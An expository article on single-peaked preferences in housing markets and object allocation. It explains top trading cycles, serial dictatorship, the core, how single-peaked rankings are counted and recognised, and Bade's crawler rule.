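# Single-peaked preferences over indivisible objects: what the domain is and which allocation rules it makes possible

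## What is being allocated, and what makes a rule good?

Some goods, such as a house, a dormitory room, a parking space or a starting time, have to go whole to one person. Economists call them indivisible objects. A person's preferences over such objects are single-peaked when the objects can be placed on a line, by size or by hour for instance, so that the person has one favourite and likes the others less the farther they lie from it on the same side. A family with an ideal house size has preferences of this kind, as does a worker who wants to start at nine and prefers ten to eleven. Economists who study the subject ask what an organiser can achieve, in handing out objects or helping owners trade them, when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. They compare this with what the organiser can achieve when people may rank the objects in any order.

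The basic model has $n$ agents and $n$ objects, and each agent receives exactly one object. Each agent ranks all the objects from best to worst, without ties, and cares only about the object she receives. Agents cannot pay one another. An allocation specifies which object each agent receives. There are six possible allocations with three agents and three objects, and more than 3.6 million with ten of each.

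The problem depends on who owns the objects at the start. Tamura and Hosseini (2022), in *The crawler*, call it an object allocation problem when the agents own the objects collectively, as when a college fills an empty dormitory, and an object reallocation problem when each agent already owns one object, called the agent's endowment. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced the reallocation problem in 1974 with houses as their example, and it is still called a "housing market" even when the objects are not houses. In kidney exchange, for instance, Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, treat each patient as the owner of a willing live donor, whom the patient may trade for a more suitable one.

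### Rules and requirements

A profile is a list of preferences, one for each agent. A rule is a function that selects one allocation for every profile that the agents might report. The set of rankings that agents may hold and report is the domain, and the unrestricted domain contains every strict ranking of the objects. With three objects there are six rankings, hence 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles for three agents, and one can picture a rule as a table with 216 rows and an allocation written in each. (Usage varies a little. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, define a domain as a set of whole profiles, and note that much of the older literature means a set of individual rankings, which is the sense here.)

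Most such tables are bad rules. One of them gives agent 1 the first object in every row, whatever the agents want. Economists judge rules by requirements they call axioms. The word is slightly misleading. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) points out that axioms in this field are supposed to be obviously desirable, rather than obviously true as in logic, and have to be defended on grounds outside the mathematics.

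Three axioms carry most of the weight, and a single small example can illustrate them. Owners 1, 2 and 3 own houses 1, 2 and 3, numbered from smallest to largest. Owner 1 has outgrown her house and wants the largest, while the other two want the smallest:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | house 3 | house 2 | house 1 |
| Owner 2 | house 1 | house 2 | house 3 |
| Owner 3 | house 1 | house 2 | house 3 |

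An allocation is *efficient* when no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Leaving all three owners where they are is inefficient, since owners 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping.

*Individual rationality* holds when no agent receives an object worse than their endowment. Moving owner 2 into house 3 would violate it. The requirement matters only in reallocation, where agents already own objects.

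A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. It is easy to design a rule that violates this by accident. Suppose a housing office serves all first choices before considering any second choices, and settles clashes by seniority. A junior applicant whose favourite room is popular can gain by ranking her second choice first, because that room may be taken before the office reaches second choices.

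In symbols, write $P$ for the true profile, $\varphi_i(P)$ for the object that the rule $\varphi$ gives agent $i$, and $R_i$ for "at least as good in agent $i$'s true ranking". Strategy-proofness then demands

$$\varphi_i(P)\; R_i\; \varphi_i(P_i', P_{-i})$$

for every profile $P$, every agent $i$ and every false report $P_i'$ in the domain, where $P_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' reports. Sönmez and Ünver defend the requirement partly on grounds of fairness, since not every student is sophisticated enough to manipulate a rule successfully. They add that it also spares people the work of guessing what everyone else will report.

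Efficiency and individual rationality are properties of a single allocation. A rule is called efficient or individually rational on a domain only if the allocation it selects has that property at every profile in the domain.

### Serial dictatorship

When the agents own the objects in common, a queue is the obvious procedure, and it works. This rule, called a serial dictatorship, fixes the order of the agents in advance. The first agent takes her favourite object, the next takes his favourite among those left, and so on until the objects run out. If owners 1, 2 and 3 had no claims on their houses and chose in that order, agent 1 would take house 3, agent 2 house 1, and agent 3 the remaining house 2. If agent 3 chose first instead, she would get house 1 and agent 2 would get house 2.

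The queue is strategy-proof because each agent chooses once, from a set that her own report cannot change. It is efficient because the first agent gets her favourite object, and each later agent could do better only by taking an object from someone ahead of her. The formal properties do not cover equal treatment, so organisers usually draw the order at random to provide it.

A queue can leave an owner with a house he likes less than his own, which violates individual rationality. If we change owner 1's ideal in the example to house 2 and let the agents choose in the order 3, 1, 2, then agent 3 takes house 1, agent 1 takes house 2, and agent 2, who owned house 2, must move into house 3, which he ranks last. Universities have had the same problem with tenants who already occupy a room. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2024), Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Harvard and several others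 let such tenants either keep their room or give it up to join the queue. Tenants who give up a room risk getting a worse one, so some stay although they would like to move. Other people who want their rooms then cannot get them, so the queue fails efficiency as well as individual rationality.

### Top trading cycles

For agents who own their objects, the standard rule is top trading cycles, or TTC. Shapley and Scarf published it and credited it to the mathematician David Gale. It runs in rounds:

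1. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite object among those still in the market. She may point to herself.
2. At least one cycle of pointing agents appears. Every agent in a cycle receives the object she points to, and leaves with it.
3. If any agents remain, they point again, each to the owner of the best object still left.

There must be a cycle because the number of agents is finite. A path that starts at any agent and follows the pointing must eventually return to an agent it has already passed, and the part of the path between those two visits is a cycle. Each round removes at least one agent, so the procedure ends within $n$ rounds.

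In the example, owner 1 points to owner 3, and owners 2 and 3 both point to owner 1. Owners 1 and 3 form a cycle, swap houses and leave. In the next round owner 2 is alone, points to himself and stays in house 2.

All three axioms hold. No owner gets a house worse than her endowment, because her own house stays in the market until she leaves and she never points to one she likes less. Efficiency holds for much the same reason as it does for the queue. Everyone who trades in the first round gets her favourite house, and everyone who trades in the next gets her favourite of those left, so nobody can do better without making someone who left earlier worse off.

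Strategy-proofness is harder to prove. Roth (1982), in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, proved it with two observations. First, an agent's report has no effect on the cycles that form before she leaves, since she is in none of them. Second, if a chain of agents leads to her, each pointing to the next, it stays intact for as long as she remains in the market, because nobody in it changes favourite while that favourite is still there. Now suppose that a lie would win her a certain house in round five. If she tells the truth and leaves before then, she leaves with her favourite from a set that still included that house. If she is still present in round five, the same chain runs from that house's owner to her and stays intact until she leaves, so she can close the cycle whenever the house becomes the best one left. In either case, the lie gains her nothing. In the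 example, owner 2 may well resent the result, but he cannot stop owners 1 and 3 from trading, since they point at each other whatever he reports.

### The core

TTC also protects a group's ownership right to withdraw and trade among themselves, which individual rationality does not cover. An allocation is in the core if no group of agents could redistribute their own endowments among themselves so that at least one member is better off and none is worse off. For a group of one, this condition is individual rationality, and for the group of all agents, it is efficiency. The core also requires it for every group in between.

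In the example, exactly two of the six possible allocations are both efficient and individually rational. Owner 1 gets house 3 in both, and house 1 goes to either owner 2 or owner 3. If owner 2 gets house 1 and owner 3 gets house 2, owners 1 and 3 can object. By swapping their own houses, they would leave owner 1 with house 3 as before and give owner 3 house 1, which owner 3 prefers to house 2. That allocation is therefore outside the core, which contains only the TTC outcome. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, proved that when preferences are strict, the core always contains exactly one allocation, and top trading cycles finds it.

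The result depends on counting an objection as valid even if some members of the group neither gain nor lose. Shapley and Scarf required every member to gain. Owner 1 does not gain from the swap with owner 3, so under their test the objection fails and both allocations are in the core. It is reasonable to ask whether owner 1 would join such an objection. The answer matters here because Bade's crawler, the rival rule for single-peaked preferences, gives house 1 to owner 2 at this profile.

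Prices also help explain why TTC favours owner 3. Roth attaches an imaginary price to each object, equal for objects that leave in the same round and higher for those that leave earlier. In this example, houses 1 and 3 can cost two tokens each and house 2 one token. Each owner then gets the house she likes best among those she could buy by selling her own. Owner 2 wants house 1 but cannot afford it. Owner 1 prefers house 2 to her own, but owner 3 offers her house 3, which she likes best.

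### What a smaller domain changes

Most results in this field are possibility or impossibility results. A possibility result shows that at least one rule meets a given list of requirements at every profile in a domain, and an impossibility result shows that no rule does. Both depend on the list and the domain, so one can respond to an impossibility by weakening the requirements or shrinking the domain.

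Shrinking the domain helps because it leaves a rule with fewer conditions to satisfy. With three agents and three houses, the unrestricted domain has 216 profiles, and each agent has five possible lies at each profile. Strategy-proofness therefore requires 216 × 3 × 5 = 3,240 comparisons to hold. Single-peakedness with respect to size excludes the two rankings that put the middle house last. The remaining four rankings give 64 profiles and three lies for each agent, or 576 comparisons. The rule also no longer has to be efficient or individually rational at the excluded profiles.

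So a rule that has all the listed properties on a large domain also has them on every smaller domain within it. Goel and Tamura (2026) note in *TTC Domains* that TTC's good properties hold on every domain of strict rankings. An impossibility result for a large domain, however, may not hold on a smaller one. Elkind and colleagues recall the best-known case from voting, where a group chooses one option for everyone. With three or more options and no restriction on preferences, voters can manipulate every non-trivial rule, but on the single-peaked domain some non-trivial rules are immune to manipulation.

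For divisible goods, Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that no rule is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational, even with two people and two goods, given the usual range of preferences (recounted in Bossert and Weymark 2006, *Social Choice*). When each agent instead owns one indivisible object, such as a house, TTC has all three properties on the unrestricted domain, and it is the only rule that does. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, found that TTC remains the only such rule even if efficiency is replaced by the much weaker requirement that no two agents would both gain by swapping their assigned objects.

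Trading rules that satisfy all three axioms exist even without single-peakedness, so the question for trade is which further properties the restriction makes possible. A rule that satisfies the axioms on the unrestricted domain still satisfies them on a smaller one, but it may no longer be the only rule that does, which leaves room for a choice among rules. Bade (2018), in *Matching with single-peaked preferences*, looks for a rule whose incentives participants can understand more easily than those of TTC. Goel and Tamura criticise the allocations that TTC can produce. They describe a profile at which TTC gives two agents their favourite object and everyone else their second choice, although another allocation would give every agent but one a favourite and that one agent a second choice. With a hundred agents, ninety-eight would be better off under the other allocation and one would be worse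 off. On the unrestricted domain, no rule that satisfies the three axioms can select that other allocation.

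## What makes one ranking of objects single-peaked?

With three houses in order of size, a single-peaked ranking can take any form except the two that put the middle house last. With more houses the condition excludes a much larger share of rankings, and it needs a general definition. The definition starts from a reference order, a fixed arrangement of the objects on a line by size, hour or location. Write $a < b$ when $a$ comes before $b$ in that order. A strict ranking is single-peaked with respect to the order if there is an object $p$, the peak, such that

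$$b \text{ ranks above } a \quad \text{whenever} \quad a < b \le p \ \text{ or } \ p \le b < a.$$

Setting $b = p$ shows that the peak $p$ is the person's favourite object. Of two other objects on the same side of the peak, the nearer one must rank higher. Kurashita (2026), in *The lattice structure of the crawler*, uses the definition in this form and gives the examples of users exchanging reserved time slots, workers exchanging shifts and residents exchanging parking spaces along a street.

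A worker ranks five shifts, which start at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, in the order 9, 10, 11, 8, 7. We can graph this ranking by placing the starting times from left to right and giving the best shift a height of five, the next a height of four, and so on. The heights are then 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, so the graph rises until nine and falls afterwards. The graph of every single-peaked ranking rises to the peak and then falls, except that it only falls if the peak is the first object on the line and only rises if the peak is the last. A worker who ranks the shifts 9, 11, 10, 8, 7 has heights 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, so her graph falls at ten and rises again at eleven. Her ranking is not single-peaked, but it isn't irrational, since her trains may arrive just before nine and just before eleven.

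Only the order of the heights matters, so the graph doesn't show how much worse eleven is than ten. Duncan Black introduced such curves in 1948 for committees that have to agree on a number, such as a price. Elkind and colleagues credit Kenneth Arrow with discovering the condition independently.

Whether a ranking is single-peaked depends on the reference order. The second worker's ranking would be single-peaked if the shifts were ordered 7, 8, 9, 11, 10. Every ranking is single-peaked with respect to some order, such as the order in which it lists the objects, so the condition restricts preferences only because everyone shares one reference order.

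### Two equivalent conditions

One can also define single-peakedness without mentioning a peak. The no-valley condition, which is essentially Arrow's version, requires that no object between two others ranks below both. The interval condition requires that, for every object $x$, the objects at least as good as $x$ form an unbroken stretch of the line. Both conditions are equivalent to the original definition, and the proof takes three short arguments.

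A single-peaked ranking has no valley, meaning that for any three objects $a < b < c$, $b$ never ranks below both $a$ and $c$. This is because $b$ ranks above $a$ if it is at the peak or before it, and above $c$ if it is after the peak.

A ranking with no valley satisfies the interval condition. If the condition fails, then for some $x$, the objects at least as good as $x$ include $a$ and $c$ but not some $b$ between them. Since $b$ ranks below $x$, it ranks below both $a$ and $c$, so it is a valley.

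Finally, assume the interval condition, let $p$ be the favourite object, and take $a < b \le p$. The objects at least as good as $a$ include $a$ and $p$, so they must also include $b$. Since there are no ties, $b$ ranks above $a$. The same argument works on the other side of $p$, so the ranking satisfies the original definition.

The no-valley condition is the easiest to check, because it only needs checking for triples of neighbouring objects on the line. If some object between $a$ and $c$ ranks below both, then the worst object in the stretch from $a$ to $c$ is neither $a$ nor $c$. It therefore has a neighbour on each side within the stretch, and both rank above it. With ten objects, this means checking eight triples instead of 120.

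Under the interval condition, the second-best object must be next to the peak, and each later object must extend the stretch of objects already ranked by one place, to the left or to the right. For the first worker, the stretch grows from 9 to 9–10, then to 9–11, 8–11 and 7–11. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-peaked ranking as one in which, for every number $t$, the top $t$ objects form an interval of the line.

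### When objects leave

Many allocation rules work in rounds and remove objects along the way. A single-peaked ranking stays single-peaked after any such removal. Of any three remaining objects, the one between the other two on the line did not rank below both of them at the start. Removing other objects changes neither the order of these three on the line nor their ranking, so this is still true. The ranking of the remaining objects is therefore single-peaked along the remaining line.

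The peak may move, however. If the shifts at nine and ten go to other people, the first worker ranks the remaining shifts 11, 8, 7, and her peak moves to eleven. In general, when a favourite object is removed, the new favourite is the nearest remaining object on one side or the other.

The crawler, the trading rule that Bade designed for single-peaked preferences, relies on this, whereas top trading cycles uses only each agent's best remaining object. At each step of the crawler, the organiser compares the house that an owner currently occupies with the next larger house still in the market. If the owner prefers the current house, the organiser infers that no larger house would be better. This is correct because if a still larger house ranked above the current one, the next larger house would lie between two better ones, forming a valley. The inference remains safe in later rounds only because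 removing houses cannot create a valley.

This is worth proving because a closely related condition can fail when an object is removed. Suppose that the objects are rooms along corridors that branch, and that each person likes rooms less the farther they lie from her favourite along any path. Room $x$ is at the junction, and rooms $a$, $b$ and $c$ are at the ends of three corridors. Three people all rank $x$ first, and then rank the other rooms $a, b, c$, or $b, c, a$, or $c, a, b$. All three rankings fit the floor plan. Elkind and colleagues note that if someone takes $x$, the rankings of the remaining rooms no longer fit any plan of this kind. Three rooms can only be connected in a line, and nobody may rank the middle room of a line last. But each of the three rooms is ranked last by someone, so none of them can be in the middle.

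### How many rankings qualify

Four houses, numbered by size, have 24 possible rankings, of which eight are single-peaked:

| Peak | Single-peaked rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| House 1 | 1 2 3 4 |
| House 2 | 2 1 3 4; 2 3 1 4; 2 3 4 1 |
| House 3 | 3 2 1 4; 3 2 4 1; 3 4 2 1 |
| House 4 | 4 3 2 1 |

The simplest way to count the single-peaked rankings is to fill the ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, because any other object would lie between two better ones. Once that object is removed, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until a single object is left for the top place. With $m$ objects there are $m-1$ choices between two ends, which gives $2^{m-1}$ rankings. Different choices give different rankings, and each ranking is single-peaked because the objects above any given place form an unbroken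 stretch of the line. According to *Map of Elections* (2024), Monjardet attributes the count to a 1962 work by Kreweras.

For five objects, the formula gives 16 single-peaked rankings out of 120 possible rankings. For ten objects, it gives 512 out of 3,628,800, or about one in seven thousand.

The condition does not restrict how someone ranks objects on opposite sides of the peak against each other. If house 2 is the favourite, house 3 must rank above house 4, but house 1 may come before both, between them or after both. A worker who wants to start at nine may prefer eleven to eight because she hates early mornings, or seven to ten because she has to collect a child in the afternoon. An organiser who knows only her peak cannot tell which shift she would want if somebody else took nine o'clock. The peak determines the whole ranking only when it is at an end of the line.

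More generally, a peak in position $k$ has $k-1$ objects on one side and $m-k$ on the other. The order within each side is fixed, and the two sides can interleave in any way, which gives

$$\binom{m-1}{k-1}$$

rankings with that peak. With ten objects, only one ranking has the smallest object as its peak, but 126 have the fifth.

This unevenness matters when simulating such markets. Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, shows that building a ranking from the bottom up, with a fair coin toss for each choice, makes all single-peaked rankings equally likely. A method due to Vincent Conitzer draws the peak first, with equal chances for every object, and then repeatedly adds the next object to the left or right at random. With ten objects, the ranking that runs from smallest to largest has a chance of 1 in 512 under the coin tosses and 1 in 10 under Conitzer's method. Both methods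 are valid but describe different populations, and *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) considers both when generating preferences.

### Order rather than distance

Ranking objects by how close they are to an ideal is a stronger condition than single-peakedness. It comes from unfolding, a model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs developed from 1950 onwards, in which every object has a numerical position on a line, every person has an ideal point on the same line, and people rank the objects by their distance from that point. Leaving ties aside, such rankings are always single-peaked, because the objects at least as good as $x$ are those within a certain distance of the ideal point, and these form an unbroken stretch. But once the positions are fixed, a single-peaked ranking may not match the distances from any ideal point.

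Let the four houses measure 60, 80, 100 and 140 square metres. A family prefers house 1 to house 2 if its ideal size is below 70, the midpoint between them, and prefers house 2 if its ideal is above 70. Each of the six pairs of houses has such a midpoint: 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. They cut the line into seven segments, and all families whose ideal lies in the same segment have the same ranking:

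| Ideal size in square metres | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| below 70 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 70 to 80 | 2 1 3 4 |
| 80 to 90 | 2 3 1 4 |
| 90 to 100 | 3 2 1 4 |
| 100 to 110 | 3 2 4 1 |
| 110 to 120 | 3 4 2 1 |
| above 120 | 4 3 2 1 |

The single-peaked ranking 2 3 4 1 is missing because no ideal size produces it. A family with this ranking prefers 80 square metres to 100, so its ideal would have to be below 90. It also prefers 140 to 60, so its ideal would have to be above 100. Yet the family's tastes are sensible. It would like a fairly small house but could not fit into 60 square metres, and it would put up with cleaning the largest house if it had to.

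van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, shows that four options always produce a conflict of this kind. If the midpoint of the inner pair comes before the midpoint of the outer pair, as it does here, 2 3 4 1 drops out. If the midpoints come in the opposite order, 3 2 1 4 drops out instead. Reducing house 4 from 140 to 110 square metres is enough to switch from one case to the other, although the houses still stand in the same order of size.

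The argument extends to any number of objects. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, each with a midpoint, and crossing a midpoint reverses the ranking of exactly one pair. If no two midpoints coincide, the line has

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + 1$$

segments, each with its own ranking. That makes 11 rankings for five objects, against 16 single-peaked ones, and 46 for ten objects, against 512. Equal spacing makes many midpoints coincide and reduces the number further. Ten hourly shifts have only 17 distinct midpoints, so ranking by distance allows only 18 strict rankings.

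The missing rankings are more than slight variations on those that remain. Faliszewski and colleagues compared the two domains for eight objects, which allow 128 single-peaked rankings and 29 distance-based ones. For each domain, they chose a few representative rankings and counted the swaps of adjacent objects needed to turn each of the other rankings into its nearest representative. By this measure, the single-peaked domain was clearly more diverse.

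Any single-peaked ranking, taken alone, fits the distance model if we place the peak at zero, the second-best object one unit away on its own side, the third-best two units away, and so on. The model becomes restrictive when everyone has to use the same positions. Shared positions may be reasonable in some cases. In *Techniques for secondary analysis*, van Schuur describes a study in which psychologists ranked four statements about what shapes human behaviour, ranging from the environment to inborn traits. They produced only six of the 24 possible rankings, and all six fit a single set of positions. Parking spaces are another natural case, if residents care only about how far they have to walk. A common scale is harder to defend for house sizes or working hours, where too little and too much cause different kinds of trouble. A rule designed for the single-peaked domain does not need a common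 scale, and it keeps its good properties if people do rank by distance.

### Ties and the mirror image

Distance also produces ties. A worker who wants to start at nine, and cares only about how far a shift's start is from nine, is indifferent between eight and ten. Her graph still has a single peak, but her ranking is not strict. Ties can also occur at the top, as when a family likes 80 and 100 square metres equally and prefers both to anything else. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) defines preferences as single-plateaued when the best objects form one unbroken stretch, with desirability strictly rising up to that stretch and strictly falling after it. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) traces the idea to a book that Black published in 1958. Below the plateau, an object on the left may tie with one on the right, but two objects on the same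 side may not tie, so three objects can never all tie there.

Bade uses a looser definition, in which an object nearer the peak need only be at least as good as one farther out on the same side. Objects on the same side can therefore tie, which makes the quick check of neighbouring objects unreliable. If four objects have heights 2, 1, 1, 2, no object is strictly worse than both of its neighbours, yet the middle two form a valley.

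A ranking is single-dipped exactly when its reverse is single-peaked, so there are again $2^{m-1}$ single-dipped rankings. Each person has a worst object and, on either side of it, prefers objects that are farther away. Elkind and colleagues give the example of residents who want a polluting factory as far from their homes as possible. Similarly, a worker with a regular midday appointment might prefer a very early or very late shift to anything in between. With three or more objects, the only rankings that are both single-peaked and single-dipped are the left-to-right order along the line and its reverse.

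Single-dipped preferences are defined as the mirror image of single-peaked ones, but the results for trade differ. A single-dipped ranking always has one end of the line at the top, so in every round of top trading cycles all the agents want one of the same two objects. A single-peaked ranking can have any object at the top. Goel and Tamura report that top trading cycles remains the only efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule when preferences are single-dipped. When preferences are single-peaked, other rules also have these three properties. *Object reallocation problems with single-dipped preferences* (2023) examines the single-dipped case in detail.

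## When is a whole domain of preferences single-peaked?

Single-peakedness restricts preferences only when everyone shares one reference order, because any single ranking is single-peaked with respect to several orders. Placing the favourite object on a line and then adding each next-best object at either end of the row produces such an order. With $m$ objects, there are $2^{m-1}$ of these orders, or 512 for ten objects.

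Economists use "single-peaked" in three ways. Tamura and Hosseini call a profile single-peaked if some order fits every ranking in it. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, apply the term to a set of rankings, again requiring one common order. Kurashita fixes the order in advance and includes in the domain all $2^{m-1}$ rankings that fit it.

A theorem has to specify which of these it assumes. Rules that work well on the full domain also work well on any part of it, but other results can fail on a part. Bade proves that, with three or more owners, the crawler and top trading cycles are different rules on the full domain. But if three owners may report only the two rankings with house 2 on top, 2 1 3 and 2 3 1, the domain is still single-peaked by size and the two rules agree at every profile. Under both, owner 2 keeps house 2, and owners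 1 and 3 swap if both want to.

If a theorem assumes only that the profile is single-peaked, what one person may report depends on what the others report. Suppose that one person ranks three rooms $a\,b\,c$ and a second ranks them $b\,c\,a$. A third person may then report any ranking that does not put $b$ last. If the second person switches to $a\,c\,b$, the third may put $b$ last but not $a$. Checking strategy-proofness means comparing the truth with every permitted lie, and here the permitted lies change with the other people's reports. Elkind and colleagues point out that this problem disappears once the order is fixed, because each person's set of permitted rankings then doesn't depend on anyone else.

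An organiser who is unsure which of two orders is right cannot get a single-peaked domain by allowing every ranking that fits either one. With three houses, the order 1, 2, 3 excludes the rankings that put house 2 last, and the order 1, 3, 2 excludes those that put house 3 last. No ranking puts both last, so the combined domain contains all six possible rankings. With more objects, the combined domain excludes some rankings, but no single order fits all those that remain. *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains* (2021) treats such combinations as a separate class, the multiple single-peaked domains.

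### Rankings that cannot share an order

The branching corridors are the simplest example of a domain that is not single-peaked. Three people rank the rooms at the ends of the corridors $a\,b\,c$, $b\,c\,a$ and $c\,a\,b$. Single-peaked preferences never rank the middle of three rooms last, but each of these rooms is last for someone, so none can be in the middle. Any two of the rankings are still single-peaked on a shared order. For example, $a\,b\,c$ and $b\,c\,a$ both fit the order $a, b, c$.

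With only three objects, a profile can fail in no other way. If some object is never last, we can put it in the middle and every ranking fits. With more objects, one further kind of conflict is possible. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that a profile is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of these patterns:

- three objects, each of which someone ranks below the other two;
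- four objects $a, b, c, d$ and two people, one of whom ranks $a$ and $d$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, while the other ranks $c$ and $d$ above $b$ and $b$ above $a$.

The four-object pattern occurs when two families rank four flats $d\,a\,b\,c$ and $d\,c\,b\,a$. Each of $a$ and $c$ is last for one family, so they must be at the ends of the line. That leaves the orders $a, b, d, c$ and $a, d, b, c$, and their reverses. The order $a, b, d, c$ fails for the first family, which prefers both $a$ and $d$ to $b$, the flat between them. The order $a, d, b, c$ fails for the second family, which prefers both $d$ and $c$ to $b$, again the flat between them. So two people can have rankings that no single order fits, although two people can never produce the three-object pattern.

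The theorem gives a short way to prove that a profile is not single-peaked. Ten objects have 1,814,400 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. To show that none of them fits the profile, it is enough to point to three people and three objects, or to two people and four objects. The same test works for a domain if we treat it as a profile with one person for each permitted ranking.

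The stricter model in which people rank objects by distance from an ideal point has no such test. Elkind and colleagues describe a 2017 proof by Jiehua Chen, Kirk Pruhs and Gerhard Woeginger that no finite list of patterns can identify the profiles that fit it. The proof uses profiles in which each person's ranking implies that one pair of objects is closer together than the next pair, and the last person's ranking implies that the last pair is closer together than the first. These rankings contradict each other as a set, but become consistent if any one person is removed. Since such cycles can be of any length, checking groups of people up to a fixed size is not enough.

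### Finding the order from reports

Suppose that an analyst has three residents' rankings of five rooms but has never seen the floor plan:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Resident 1 | $a\,e\,d\,b\,c$ |
| Resident 2 | $b\,c\,e\,a\,d$ |
| Resident 3 | $e\,b\,a\,c\,d$ |

She could try all the possible orders, but there is a much faster method, which works from the ends of the line towards the middle. In the version given by Elkind and colleagues, it runs as follows:

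1. List every object that someone ranks last among the objects not yet placed. If there are three or more, stop, because no order fits.
2. If the right end of the line is still empty, place a lone listed object in the leftmost free position. If there are two, place one on each side. Return to step 1.
3. Once both ends are occupied, let $l$ and $r$ be the innermost objects placed on the left and right. A listed object $x$ must go next to $r$ if someone ranks $l$ above $x$ and $x$ above $r$, and also prefers some other unplaced object to $x$. It must go next to $l$ if someone ranks $r$ above $x$ and $x$ above $l$, with the same proviso.
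4. Stop if one object has to go on both sides, or if two objects have to go on the same side. Otherwise place the listed objects, choosing freely where the reports allow it, and return to step 1. The last object fills the remaining gap.

Step 3 puts $x$ next to $r$ to avoid a valley in that person's ranking. If $x$ went next to $l$, it would lie between $l$ and her favourite unplaced object, and she ranks both above $x$.

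In the example, each resident ranks either $c$ or $d$ last, so the analyst puts $d$ at the left end and $c$ at the right. Among the remaining rooms $a$, $b$ and $e$, resident 1 ranks $b$ last and the other two rank $a$ last. Resident 1 ranks $d$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, so $b$ must go next to $c$. Resident 2 ranks $c$ above $a$ and $a$ above $d$, so $a$ must go next to $d$. Room $e$ goes between them, and the order is $d, a, e, b, c$.

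The method fails for two families who rank four flats $d\,a\,b\,c$ and $d\,c\,b\,a$. Flats $a$ and $c$ go to the ends, and both families rank $b$ last of the remaining two. The first family's ranking requires $b$ to be next to $c$ and the second's requires it to be next to $a$, so the method stops. Elkind and colleagues show that whenever the method stops without an order, the profile contains one of Ballester and Haeringer's two patterns. This also proves the harder half of the theorem, that every profile without the patterns is single-peaked.

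John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published the earliest algorithm for this problem in 1986. They turned the profile into a table of zeros and ones with a column for each object. Each person has one row for their top object, another for their top two, and so on, with ones marking the objects in that row's set. An order fits the profile exactly when arranging the columns in that order makes the ones in every row consecutive, and a standard algorithm can find such an order if there is one. The running time grows in proportion to $m^2n$ for $n$ people and $m$ objects.

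The method of working inwards from the ends goes back to Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne in 1994. Bruno Escoffier, Jérôme Lang and Meltem Öztürk reduced the time to the order of $mn$ in 2008. That is about as fast as possible, since the rankings have $mn$ entries to read. For fifty objects and a thousand people, $mn$ is 50,000 and $m^2n$ is 2.5 million.

### When several orders fit

The residents' rankings left the analyst no choice except which end to call the left. Other profiles fit orders that are not just mirror images of each other. Tamura and Hosseini give an example with six owners and six houses, where the numbers are only labels:

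| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Owners 1, 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |
| Owners 4, 5 and 6 | 2 1 5 3 6 4 |

Both rankings fit the orders (6, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (6, 5, 2, 1, 3, 4) and their reverses, but no others.

Houses 1 and 2 can change places on the line because all six owners rank them as their top two. Doignon and Falmagne found the general rule. If everybody ranks a set of objects above all others, that set forms an unbroken stretch of the line, and reversing the stretch gives another order that fits. Starting from any order that fits, such reversals produce all the others. If there are $k$ such sets with at least two objects, counting the set of all objects, then $2^k$ orders fit. Here $k$ is two, because the only such sets are the pair of houses 1 and 2 and the full set of six. If two people have exactly opposite rankings, $k$ is one and the order is unique except for its reverse.

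The crawler selects the same allocation whichever of the fitting orders the organiser uses. For other purposes the choice can matter, because the orders permit different rankings. If a new owner ranks the houses 1 5 6 2 3 4, her ranking fits the order 6, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 but not 6, 5, 2, 1, 3, 4, where house 2 lies between her two favourites. We can't determine from the original six rankings whether hers should count as permissible.

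### Who sets the order?

Bade starts from an objective order of the houses, such as size, energy efficiency or position from south to north. Tamura and Hosseini add price and distance from a school or the business district. An organiser can announce an order based on any of these measures, or on the starting times of shifts, before asking for preferences, and nobody's report can change that order. The organiser still has to choose the right measure, because families may have an ideal size but no ideal price, and the cheapest house need not be the smallest.

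An analyst who only wants to describe a set of preferences can instead infer the order from the reports. This is riskier when a rule will use the order to allocate objects, because each person's report then helps determine the order. Elkind and colleagues note that a manipulator in voting could change the order this way, and they consider a fixed, commonly known order the more natural assumption. The crawler's result doesn't depend on which order is chosen for a given profile, but this doesn't remove the risk, because a lie changes the profile.

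Even with an announced order, the organiser must make sure that the reports fit it. Suppose that owner 1 ranks three houses 3 2 1, while owners 2 and 3 each like their own house best. If everyone is truthful, the crawler leaves all three where they are. But owner 1 could report 3 1 2, which is not single-peaked by size. Under the rule as Bade describes it, the organiser sees that owner 1 prefers house 1 to house 2, infers that she doesn't want a larger house, and gives her the best house on her list, which is house 3. Owner 2 then gets house 1 and owner 3 gets house 2, so both are worse off than if they had kept their own houses. Owner 1 gets her best house by lying instead of her worst by telling the truth. If such reports are allowed, the rule is therefore neither strategy-proof nor individually rational.

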